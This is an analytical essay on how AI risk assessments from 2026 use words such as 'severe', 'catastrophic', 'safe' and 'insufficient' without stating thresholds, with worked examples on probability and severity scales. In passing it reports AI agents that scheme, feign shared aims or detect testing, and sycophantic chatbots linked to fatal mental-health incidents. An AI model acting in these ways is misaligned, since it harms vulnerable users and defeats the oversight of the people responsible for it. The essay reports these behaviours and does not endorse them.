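# Evaluative Words in AI Risk Findings: "Catastrophic", "Severe" and "Safe"

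## What "severe", "catastrophic" and "safe" do in a risk finding

Scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) use words such as "severe", "catastrophic" and "safe" to report what AI systems might do to people. These words are both descriptions and evaluations. A severe harm is large and matters, while a system is safe if it seldom hurts anyone and people have some reason to rely on it. Using these words requires a standard for how large or rare a harm must be for the word to apply, which authors often don't state.

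The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on the most capable AI systems, states that some risks from these systems already cause harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that a few years later criminals use an AI system to break into the computers of a region's hospitals. Treatment stops for a week, and forty patients die as a result. Has a severe risk materialised?

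Nobody can tell whether the attack was severe without knowing what the report measures: deaths, injuries, money, the number of people who went without treatment, or some mixture of these. If it measures deaths, the reader also needs the threshold at which "severe" begins to apply. The attack was severe if the threshold is ten deaths but not if it is a thousand. No experiment shows which number is right, so it matters who picked it and for what purpose. An insurer, a health ministry and the company that sold the AI system might each choose a different one. The report's glossary defines "risk", "hazard" and "safety" but not "severe".

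### Risk, severity and probability

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, and probability is how likely it is to happen. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, although the first harm is fifty times as severe as the second. Multiplying probability by severity suits harms that recur often, such as road accidents, because the average toll over many cases comes close to the expected one. It is a poorer guide to an event that happens once or never, because the toll in the 1% case will be either zero or 1,000, not ten. It also requires a single numerical scale for every kind of harm, and it is far from obvious how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

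"Severe" concerns only one of the two factors. The words "if they materialise" take the harm as given, and "could" commits the authors to no particular probability. Someone can therefore accept the finding and still think the risk tiny, on the ground that the chance is one in a million. For the same reason, ten quiet years would not refute it. (The finding also uses "risk" in a looser, everyday sense. What materialises is a harmful event, and a combination of two quantities cannot do that.)

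The threshold for using a word such as "severe" can be confused with a "risk threshold", which Bengio and colleagues define as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when a risk exceeds it. A risk threshold is a rule for decisions, whereas a harm can pass the threshold for "severe" before anyone has decided what, if anything, to do about it.

### Thick and thin terms

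Philosophers have studied words that both describe and evaluate, mostly in ethics. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He adapted it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" with no evaluative meaning. The idea is older, since R. M. Hare had distinguished "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952.

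Thin terms are general words of praise and blame, such as "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "ought". Thick terms, such as "cruel", "selfish", "courageous" and "generous", also describe what they evaluate. Calling an act bad reveals almost nothing about it beyond the speaker's condemnation, while calling it selfish also conveys that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, not every bad act fits that description. Williams held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains. Whether they apply depends on the facts, and when they do, they typically indicate a reason for doing something.

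"Severe" looks like a word of this kind. Whether it fits the hospital attack depends on how many people died, and a ministry that accepts that the attack was severe has a reason to look into hospital security.

### A threshold that moves with context

"Severe" and "safe" have a second property, which they share with words that nobody thinks of as moral. They are gradable: one harm can be more severe than another, as one person can be taller than another. Linguists commonly analyse such words with a scale and a cut-off. Applied to "severe", the analysis reads:

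*x* is severe in context *c* if and only if *s*(*x*) ≥ *θ*(*c*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the position of the harm on a scale of severity, and *θ*(*c*) is the threshold in that context. A change in the threshold can make a true sentence false even if the harm stays the same. Similarly, a man of 1.85 metres is tall in most offices but short on a professional basketball team.

In *Vagueness and Grammar*, the linguist Christopher Kennedy analyses words of this type. In one of his examples, the standard for "expensive" is much higher when people are talking about missions to outer space. Researchers broadly agree that context shifts the standard in this way, but how it does so is much less clear. Kennedy leaves open how much the sentence determines and how much the surrounding context does. In conversation, people can ask which standard the speaker means, but a written assessment goes to ministries in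 many countries, and forty deaths may look very different in a state of 300,000 people than in one of a billion.

The cut-off is usually blurred as well. Van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* summarises a philosophical discussion in which vague words are "tolerant", meaning that a small change in the thing described doesn't affect whether the word applies. If a disaster with 10,000 deaths is catastrophic, so is one with 9,999, yet enough steps of that size lead to a disaster with no deaths. Any number in a definition will therefore look arbitrary at its edge. This results from making the word precise and isn't evidence that the author chose the number badly.

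Van Rooij also separates relative adjectives, such as "tall", from absolute ones, such as "flat". "Safe" can be read as absolute, meaning that a system carries no risk, or as relative, meaning that its risk is low enough. Hardly anything is safe in the absolute sense. Gaio (2009) treats "safe" and "dangerous" as a gradable pair and notes that inferences with "safe" hold in only one direction. If it is safe to drive fast in Des Moines, it is safe to drive there, but the reverse does not follow. By the same logic, a finding that an AI system is safe under close supervision does not imply that it is safe without supervision.

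### Are these words really thick?

A word is not evaluative just because its threshold can move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "tall" among plainly descriptive terms, with "red" and "water". A sceptic can therefore argue that "severe" works like "tall", placing a harm high on a scale while all the badness comes from the noun beside it.

A linguistic test gives the sceptic some support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it sounds contradictory to say that an act was cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel. But "The storm over the empty ocean was severe, and not bad in any way" sounds fine. "The harm was severe, and not bad in any way" sounds wrong, but so does the same sentence with "slight" in place of "severe", which suggests that the problem comes from "harm". The test gives the sceptic less support on "catastrophic", because it is hard to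 make sense of a catastrophe that was not bad for anyone.

The opposing reply is that the severity scale is itself evaluative. Height can be measured with a tape, but to rank a death, a lost livelihood and a leaked medical record by severity, somebody has to decide how much each one matters. The evaluation is then already inside *s*(*x*) before anyone sets a threshold. The evaluative reading of "safe" has a fuller defence. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the EU-funded research project PHIL-RISK records the project's conclusion that risk and safety are thick concepts and that no purely descriptive analysis captures them. The project argued against both the view that risk is an objective property of the world (either the bridge is safe to cross or it isn't) and the view that it is a social construction with no fact behind it. It held that the evaluative side of the concepts leaves their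 objective side intact.

Even for "cruel", philosophers disagree about where the evaluation comes from. On the most widely accepted view, it is part of the word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen and others hold that it is a background implication, which listeners pick up because people rarely use such words neutrally. Samuel Scheffler has suggested that thickness comes in degrees, in which case "severe" could be a little thick. A reader can examine a risk finding without settling these disputes, because on every view the reader usually comes away with both a description and a judgment. A broad working definition that covers "severe", "catastrophic" and "safe" is therefore enough. Under this definition, a word is a thick evaluative term if it both describes and evaluates something, whether the evaluation comes from its meaning, the noun next to it or the way people use it.

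Researchers make a separate value judgment when they decide how much evidence they need to accept a claim, given how bad it would be to be wrong. That judgment affects how readily experts will report that an attack could kill forty people, whereas the value judgment in "severe" is about whether forty deaths, once everybody accepts the figure, count as severe.

### Description, standard and verdict

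A severity claim has three parts: a description of what happens and to how many people, a standard for how much harm is too much, and a verdict that the harm deserves attention or action. For the hospital attack, the description is that treatment stopped for a week and forty patients died. The standard might be that a single event that kills ten or more people is severe. The verdict is that governments should take such attacks seriously.

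Each part requires a different kind of work. Epidemiologists can check the description, but it takes some effort to estimate how many of the patients would have died anyway. Once someone has stated the standard, comparing forty with ten is arithmetic. Choosing ten as the standard takes a value judgment, which makes the finding what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical claim with such a judgment in the definition of one of its variables.

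The split also helps show where a disagreement lies. A minister and a software company may agree that an attack caused forty deaths but disagree about the threshold for "severe", and more data on the attack will not settle that. Or they may agree that the attack was severe but disagree about what to do, because the company believes that the only effective protection would slow down emergency care and cause more deaths than it prevented. The company's position is consistent, because the attack's severity is a reason to act that other reasons can outweigh. Calling a risk acceptable is a further judgment that the remaining risk is low enough to live with, given the benefits and the alternatives.

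"Safe" has the same three parts. Testers might find that a system gave dangerous instructions in 3 of 100,000 attempts (the description), compare this with a limit of 1 in 10,000 (the standard) and conclude that the public may use it (the verdict). Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. This helps with the description but doesn't set a threshold, because "unlikely" is also a matter of degree.

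An evaluative word can become descriptive when its standard is written down. Hare's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is "good effluent", a descriptive technical term in sewage disposal manuals. An engineer can certify effluent as good without admiring it. Similarly, if experts defined "catastrophic" by a certain number of deaths, their colleagues could use the word without expressing alarm, although readers who had never seen the definition would probably still take it as an expression of alarm.

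### Who writes the two international assessments

Two expert bodies now present findings of this kind to governments. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it for policymakers. Reviewers of the drafts include an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues say the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

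The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from any government. Within months of first meeting, they wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) for UN member states. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the other report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports on how to use a word is not entirely independent evidence of how experts in general use it.

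The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This clearly allows it to describe possible harms but not to recommend banning a product. Setting the standard for "severe" and judging that a harm deserves attention fall somewhere between the two, and the mandate does not settle whether scientists may do either.

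## How international AI reports use these words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February) and the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (July) use evaluative words in their most prominent findings but seldom define the threshold at which those words apply. The table shows how they use "severe", "serious", "catastrophic", "adequate" and "insufficient". The last column gives anything in the surrounding text that helps clarify the standard.

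| Source | Word | What it describes | Help with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | severe | Emerging risks, if they materialise | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | severe | Misuse, failures and disruption in settings such as healthcare | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | serious | Possible effects on society of waiting for conclusive evidence | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | serious | Harm to individuals from fake AI-generated content | Examples such as fraud and extortion |
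| Bengio and colleagues | adequate | Current safeguards and practices, looking ahead | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | insufficient | Current risk management techniques | None |
| United Nations | severe | Mental health incidents linked to chatbots | Examples include deaths |
| United Nations | serious | Harm from chatbots used for companionship or mental health advice | Examples include death |
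| United Nations | catastrophic | Possible outcomes of weak risk management | Examples from fraud to biotechnology |
| United Nations | catastrophic | Harm that some AI systems could cause | None |
| United Nations | adequately | Oversight of AI systems that act on their own | A list of failures that oversight misses |
| United Nations | insufficient | Developers' ability to prevent misuse of proprietary models | None |
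| United Nations | insufficient | Evidence on several aspects of AI | Too little for confident conclusions |

None of these uses comes with a numerical threshold, but the examples set an upper limit on where one could be. If an incident that kills one person counts as severe, the threshold can't be higher than one death. It could be lower, and the examples don't show whether an injury that puts someone in hospital for a month would count.

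The word "catastrophic" appears in the UN report's executive summary but not in the Safety Report's, although Bengio chairs one of the bodies that produced them and co-chairs the other.

### A glossary without "severe"

The Safety Report has a long glossary, with entries for terms as ordinary as "privacy" and "cloud computing". It defines risk partly by severity, but has no entry for "severity", "severe", "serious", "catastrophic", "adequate" or "insufficient".

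Other entries depend on the missing ones. Bengio and colleagues define risk factors as conditions that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm, and critical sectors as those where AI failures or misuse pose "especially serious risks". The entry for "risk tolerance", defined as the level of risk that an individual or organisation is willing to take on, comes closest to naming someone who sets a limit. A reader who looks up one term after another ends at severity, which has no entry.

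In defence of the glossary, its main purpose is to explain technical terms, and few readers would think of looking up "severe". Many sentences about severity also need no threshold. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that harms become less likely and less severe when technology favours defenders over attackers, which can be true whatever level of harm counts as "severe". Their repeated warning that data on the severity of harms are scarce doesn't need a threshold either.

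The gap matters when "severe" appears without explanation, as in the finding that emerging risks "could be severe". The executive summary covers eight kinds of risk, from AI-generated scams to loss of control over AI systems, but does not say which already cause harm and which are uncertain but could be severe. Most readers would probably put biological weapons and loss of control in the uncertain group, but they would have to guess where effects on jobs or on people's ability to think for themselves belong.

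The chapter on risks opens by cautioning that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action. This usefully separates three judgments, and it means that readers cannot treat the table of contents as a list of severe risks.

### "Adequate" and "insufficient" in one paragraph

The most puzzling use of these words is in the conclusion of the Safety Report, which says that contributors differ on "the extent to which current safeguards and risk management practices will prove adequate". It also reports a high degree of convergence on the core findings, one of which is that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". It is unclear how contributors can largely agree that these techniques are insufficient while disagreeing about how adequate current safeguards and practices will prove.

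The two statements don't necessarily conflict. They may concern different measures, times or purposes, or adequacy may be a matter of degree.

One reading is that the contributors disagree about degree. They may all think that safeguards fall short, with some seeing a small gap and others a huge one. The phrase "the extent to which" supports this reading.

In another reading, "insufficient" describes the present and "will prove adequate" describes the future. Later in the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems. But on this reading, measures that already fall short would have to become adequate while the systems grow more capable, which is plausible only if "current" practices include ones that people keep improving.

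The word "prove" suggests a third possibility. A contributor might think that today's safeguards give too little assurance but will turn out to have been enough, perhaps because few criminals try to get past them. Similarly, a house without a smoke alarm has insufficient protection even if it never catches fire.

The statements may also refer to different things. "Techniques" could mean single tools, each too weak by itself, and "practices" could mean the ways companies combine them. Bengio and colleagues say that several layers of safeguards make a system more robust than one. Or the statements may refer to different purposes. Bengio and colleagues expect risk management to fail to prevent some AI-related incidents, so it would be insufficient for preventing every incident but perhaps adequate for preventing the worst.

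The reading about degree needs the fewest extra assumptions and is probably the best, but the difference between the readings matters to a regulator. If all contributors think that companies' current practices fall short, every company has a reason to do more. If they only think that no single technique is enough, a company that already combines five may be doing all it should. The paragraph is consistent on either reading, so the regulator can't tell from it which one the contributors meant.

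A "high degree of convergence" is also less than unanimity, so a few contributors may simply disagree with the finding and think that risk management is already sufficient.

### Severe for one person, catastrophic for many

The UN panel applies these words to harms of very different scales. In its executive summary, the panel links sycophantic AI, meaning chatbots that flatter users and confirm what they already believe, to "several severe mental health incidents", some of them fatal. It later describes a 14-year-old boy who died after a chatbot failed to direct him to help and encouraged him to join it in an imagined reality. His mother testified about his death to the US Congress.

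"Severe" here describes how badly one person is affected, not how many people are, much as doctors use it in "severe depression". The Safety Report's finding about emerging risks is at least partly about society as a whole, so applying the UN panel's sense of "severe" to it would set the bar far too low, or at least lower than many of that report's readers would expect.

In the next paragraph of the UN summary, the panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word presumably refers to harm on a much larger scale, but the examples that follow leave this open. They concern what novices could do with AI and include fraud, disinformation, financial manipulation and biotechnology. An engineered pandemic would clearly be a catastrophe, while a single fraud usually isn't, although fraud against millions of people might be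 if their losses are added together. The panel doesn't say whether it is adding up losses in this way or simply giving examples of malicious uses of every size.

The other use of "catastrophic" has more practical weight. In its discussion of AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human oversight, the panel says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". This comes close to recommending a prohibition, despite the panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy. How much it would prohibit is unclear, because the panel does not define how much harm is catastrophic or how probable the harm must be to count as a "potential". The sentence could cover an agent that schedules hospital operations if the threshold is a hundred deaths at any probability above zero, but it might cover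 no system in use today if the threshold is a million deaths at a probability of at least 1%.

"Serious" has an even wider range. The panel uses it for deaths, for the consequences of errors in medical advice, and for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must make decisions before good evidence arrives. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", a judgment about how hard the problem is that can't be settled by counting victims.

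The panel explains some of its words for shortfalls more clearly. It says that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents because it lacks robust coverage of failures such as systems that scheme, pretend to share their developers' aims or recognise when someone is testing them. The panel gives no required detection rate, but readers learn what better oversight would have to catch. The panel also introduces its list of gaps in the evidence by saying that it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions in these areas, so "insufficient" there means insufficient for that purpose.

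Elsewhere the panel uses an evaluative word without stating a purpose. In a table on open and closed models, it describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of proprietary models as "maximum but currently insufficient". Readers can check the ranking "maximum" against the other columns, which show that a company has almost no ability to prevent misuse once it releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They can't check "insufficient" in the same way, because the table doesn't show how much misuse a developer would have to prevent for its ability to count as sufficient.

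The panel also calls current AI governance instruments fragmented and insufficient, citing the Safety Report. The citation may support only part of that sentence. If it is meant to support "insufficient", the panel has taken a word the report applies to techniques for managing risks and applied it to the laws, codes and commitments that govern AI, which could fall short for quite different reasons.

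The panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but objects that these thresholds lack standardised evaluation and external verification. This criticism of the companies is fair, but even a published threshold that outsiders dislike is easier to dispute than an unpublished one.

### How an undefined word helps people agree

Suppose a virologist and an economist are reviewing a draft about AI-assisted biological attacks. The virologist calls a harm severe if it kills at least 100 people, and thinks an attack could kill 500. The economist sets the threshold at 100,000 deaths and thinks an attack could kill a million people. Both can accept the sentence "This risk could be severe", although their thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 and their estimates by a factor of 2,000.

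In the notation used for gradable words, a contributor *i* accepts the sentence if

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≥ *θ<sub>i</sub>*

where *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is that person's estimate of the harm and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is their threshold. Unanimous acceptance shows that each estimate reaches its owner's threshold. It puts no figure on any estimate, so a reader who doesn't know the thresholds learns nothing definite about the number of deaths. If the draft said "could kill 100,000 people" instead, the virologist would object.

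"Insufficient" works in the same way, but the disagreement appears later. Say the virologist wants safeguards that block 99.9% of requests for dangerous instructions, the economist would accept 90%, and both believe that current safeguards block 80%. They agree that these are insufficient. A year later the figure rises to 95%, which satisfies the economist but not the virologist. They still agree about the data and neither has changed their mind, but they had different standards from the start, and the word "insufficient" hid this.

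Something like this seems to have happened in the two international assessments, though this is an inference from their published wording. The best evidence is in the Safety Report's conclusion, where Bengio and colleagues list "how severe risks may become" among the matters on which contributors differ. The executive summary nonetheless states that some risks could be severe. Contributors who disagree about severity can all accept that statement because it doesn't specify how severe.

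Only drafts, reviewers' comments or interviews could show whether contributors with different thresholds accepted the same sentence, or whether anyone chose a word to make that possible. Diplomats sometimes leave a term open on purpose, which they call constructive ambiguity. Scientists may instead have written ordinary English without thinking about thresholds.

Contributors to these reports need not agree with every line. The Safety Report's writing team had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where appropriate. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The United Nations likewise does not expect any panel member to endorse every point, and describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". These disclaimers allow for dissent, so leaving words undefined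 was not the only way to produce a text that everyone could accept.

### What the agreement is worth

There are good reasons to leave the words undefined. An expert on cyberattacks has no special authority to decide how many deaths make an attack severe, and a panel that tried to settle the number might spend months on it and fail. The panel would also need more than one number, because the harms in these reports include lost jobs, sexual images made without consent and weakened critical thinking. A precise threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a harm exceeds it, and Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on severity are limited for most risks.

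Countries may also want different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues say that a shared assessment lets policymakers act according to "their community's unique values and needs" while working from a common scientific foundation. A government that cares especially about child safety could treat a problem as severe even if another government considers it less serious.

This last argument holds only if the report states how large the harm is, because a government needs that information to apply its own threshold. If a report gives an estimate that a harm could kill between 50 and 5,000 people, the government can decide for itself whether that is severe. If the report states only that the harm could be severe, the government gets the experts' verdict without the information it needs to reach its own. In that case, leaving out the threshold mostly makes misunderstanding more likely.

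Both assessments do this well in places. Bengio and colleagues say that labels warning viewers about AI-generated videos have only a modest effect, and report that in one study the labels raised participants' accuracy at spotting such videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Readers can use these figures to dispute the word "modest", because accuracy doubled, or to defend it, because most people still failed. Similarly, the United Nations reports that studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, which a health ministry can compare with the rate it would accept.

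When a report uses an evaluative word without figures, it is unclear what the experts agreed on. A ministry that wants strict rules and a company that opposes them can both accurately quote the finding that risk management is insufficient. The ministry may take it to mean that companies should delay new models, while the company may take it to mean that they should spend a little more on testing.

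The problem gets worse when a report becomes a series. Bengio and colleagues say that regular assessment makes it possible to track changes over time, and the United Nations has announced regular assessments and thematic briefs from its panel. If the next edition of the Safety Report again calls risk management techniques insufficient, readers won't be able to tell from that word whether safeguards stayed the same, safeguards improved while the systems became more dangerous, or the contributors raised their expectations.

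### Two other reports from 2026

Casper and Mindermann (2026) worked with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The document is a companion to the Safety Report, in which both also had roles, so the similar vocabulary is unsurprising. They write that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not adequately cover some severe risks", but in that sentence they don't specify how much research would be adequate or which risks are severe. The sentence supports a case for more funding, but a funder would need the rest of the document to decide where to put the money.

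The glossary defines contested words such as "intelligence" (the ability to accomplish goals) but not the words for severity. According to a note, other experts define the terms differently, and the definitions show only how this document uses them. A panel could treat "severe" the same way, saying what it means by the word in its own report without telling governments or other scientists how to use it.

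Casper and Mindermann come close to stating a standard in one place. They report that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk, and explain that this refers to AI that can automate whole operations, or discover and exploit software weaknesses that matter in real attacks. This standard describes the system's capability and leaves open how many people would suffer, but testers could check whether a system meets it. The document also calls for agreed risk thresholds and for research on when a model's capabilities pose unacceptable risks, which would require its contributors to discuss some of the standards their wording leaves out.

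The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, takes a more systematic approach. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and its contributors include Chinese and foreign companies, universities and research institutes. They divide AI risks into five areas and assess the evidence and the severity separately for each. In condensed form, the assessments are:

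| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial actual harm; incidents rising rapidly |
| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial actual harm; reach expanding |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; growing risk of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm; potentially significant impacts |
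| Social cognition and structure | Long-term changes still emerging | Limited current harm; effects accumulate |
| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert assessments | Harms emerging; potential consequences severe |

Separate columns are better than a single adjective because they let a reader see that fraud is a well-documented harm today, while the case for worrying about catastrophe rests mostly on tests and expert judgment about what might happen.

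The severity column is harder to use because its entries measure different things: harm that has already occurred, how fast the number of incidents is growing, and what could happen later. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "substantial actual harm" ranks above or below "potentially significant impacts". Growth in the number of incidents does not measure severity, since each new fraud may be no worse than the last. The entry for catastrophic risks is nearly circular, since anyone who accepts that label already expects severe consequences.

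The World Internet Conference report, unlike the Safety Report, has a glossary entry for catastrophic risks. It defines catastrophic and existential risks together, as risks of major consequences that are widespread and difficult to reverse and that may threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. The definition has no numerical threshold, but it still excludes some events. For example, a cyberattack that kills forty patients in one region isn't a catastrophe in this sense, because the harm is irreversible but not widespread.

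The definition then names loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as the main causes, so the category depends partly on how a harm comes about. If an ordinary software error in an AI system shut down a continent's power grid for a month, the harm would seem to belong mainly under critical systems, however many people died.

To set priorities, the contributors compare risks by urgency and potential consequences. They explain that consequences depend on the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm, and state that they set no quantitative thresholds. Readers therefore know which features went into the judgment.

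The four reports differ most clearly over chatbots and mental health. Bengio and colleagues mention that some users have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots and note that investigations continue, but use no severity word for these cases. The United Nations calls such incidents severe, and Casper and Mindermann call them serious. The World Internet Conference discusses emotional dependence on chatbots under social cognition and structure, an area it rates as "limited current harm". These descriptions could all be right, because death is the worst harm one person can suffer, while the total harm in a broad area of risk may still be limited. But a health minister who had read only the UN report would probably give chatbots much higher priority than one who had read only the November report.

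## The choices hidden in a severity word

A precise definition of "severe" or "catastrophic" needs a threshold, but it also has to specify which harms count, what unit to measure them in, over what period and against what baseline. It must also settle whether it matters who suffers and whether they recover, and how to combine different kinds of harm. Even with a fixed threshold, each of these other choices can change whether an event meets it.

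### What goes into the count

The hospital attack killed forty patients. Others probably waited in pain for operations, the hospitals lost income, and the criminals may have copied medical records. Someone who counts only deaths will rank the attack below a ferry accident that kills sixty people, but someone who also counts pain and lost privacy may rank it above. Leaving out a kind of harm gives it a weight of zero, which is a value judgment even if the reason was practical, such as a lack of data.

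Whether severity is measured per incident or per year matters most for harms that are small and common. Suppose AI-assisted fraudsters take $1,000 from each of a million people in one year. The harm is $1,000 per fraud but $1 billion per year. People tend to think of fraud as a yearly total and of a pandemic as a single event, so a ranking of the two may compare a year of fraud with one pandemic.

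A severity word involves two choices about time. The first is the period in which the harm might begin. A 1% chance per year comes to 4.9% over five years and 63% over a century, if the chance stays the same and the years are independent. The second is how long to keep counting the consequences. If an attack delays a patient's cancer scan and the patient dies three years later, the toll includes that death only if the count covers at least three years.

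### Compared with what, and for whom

Perhaps ten of the forty patients were so ill that they would have died that week anyway, which leaves thirty deaths due to the attack. But AI may have added almost no harm if the same criminals could have broken in without it by working two weeks longer.

Both figures are useful. A hospital planning its defences needs the total, because it has to survive the attack however the criminals prepared it. A government thinking of restricting an AI model needs the added harm, since that is all the restriction could prevent. "Risk from AI" can mean either. If similar AI systems save 500 patients a year through better diagnosis, someone also has to decide whether to subtract those patients from the harm.

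A total also doesn't show who suffers or whether they can recover. A $1 billion loss counts the same whether it falls on the shareholders of one large company or on a million pensioners, and the total doesn't distinguish a region that restores its hospitals within a week from one that never does. The World Internet Conference's contributors consider reversibility when they compare risks. Many severity scales count only deaths and dollars, which is simpler but treats a permanent loss like a temporary one of the same size.

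With more than one kind of harm, the author also needs a rule for combining them. One method converts everything to a single scale and adds:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>*

Here each *h* is the amount of one kind of harm and each *w* is its weight. Few experts want to put their names to the exchange rates that this requires. The other common method rates each kind of harm separately on a ladder of levels and takes the highest rating:

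*S* = max(*L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, …, *L<sub>n</sub>*)

Rating a disaster by its worst single kind of harm avoids adding deaths to dollars, but it still requires comparing them, because putting a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level of the severity scale treats them as about equally bad. The rule also ignores accumulation, so a disaster that falls just short of the top level for every kind of harm ranks below one that reaches it for only one. Adding a new kind of harm to the scale can raise the probability of a "catastrophic" outcome but never lower it, because it adds another way to reach the top level.

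### One belief, many probabilities

Even if everyone agrees to count only deaths per event, they still have to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, and that choice can have an enormous effect.

The tool for seeing this is the exceedance probability, the probability that a harm is larger than a stated size. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that an AI-assisted attack kills more than *x* people in a given year. A simple model, similar to ones that researchers fit to wars and earthquakes, is:

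*P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) × (*x*/*x*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*a*</sup>

The model starts from a known point, *x*<sub>0</sub>, and the exponent *a* controls how quickly larger attacks become rarer. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, and the square root of 20,000 is about 141. If the chance of more than 50 deaths is 1% a year and *a* is 0.5, the chance of more than a million deaths is about 141 times lower than 1%, or about 0.007% a year. If *a* is 1, the chance is 20,000 times lower than 1%, or one in two million a year.

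| "Catastrophic" means more than | Yearly probability, *a* = 0.5 | Yearly probability, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.22% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.07% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 0.007% | 0.00005% |

An expert who accepts all the estimates in the middle column can truthfully give "the probability of catastrophe" as 1% or 0.007%, depending on what they take "catastrophe" to mean. The same expert could therefore sound alarmed in one interview and relaxed in the next without having changed their mind.

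An expert who believes the table's middle column and one who believes the right-hand column would give the same estimate for attacks that kill more than 50 people, but their estimates for attacks that kill more than a million would differ by a factor of 141. Records exist only for small incidents, so they do little to settle arguments about very large ones.

Averages have the same problem. If no attack can kill more than eight billion people, attacks that kill more than 50 cause about 12,600 deaths a year on average when *a* is 0.5, and about ten when *a* is 1. Lowering the ceiling to a million deaths reduces the 12,600 to about 140, so almost all of the 12,600 comes from the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

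Real risks needn't follow this formula. A poison that doesn't spread from person to person may only be able to harm a limited number of people, while a contagious disease may become harder to stop once the outbreak passes a certain size. But whenever probability falls steeply as harm increases, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold, and AI laws and company policies set very different thresholds.

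### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked specialists for such probabilities in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

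The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. They rated severity only for risks on which they had declared expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Each expert distributed 100 points across five levels of harm that a risk might cause over the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

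A severity rubric defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. These are three of them, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
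| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven kinds of harm are toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, loss of privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. Under the "max" rule, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level among them, according to the online results of MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the work.

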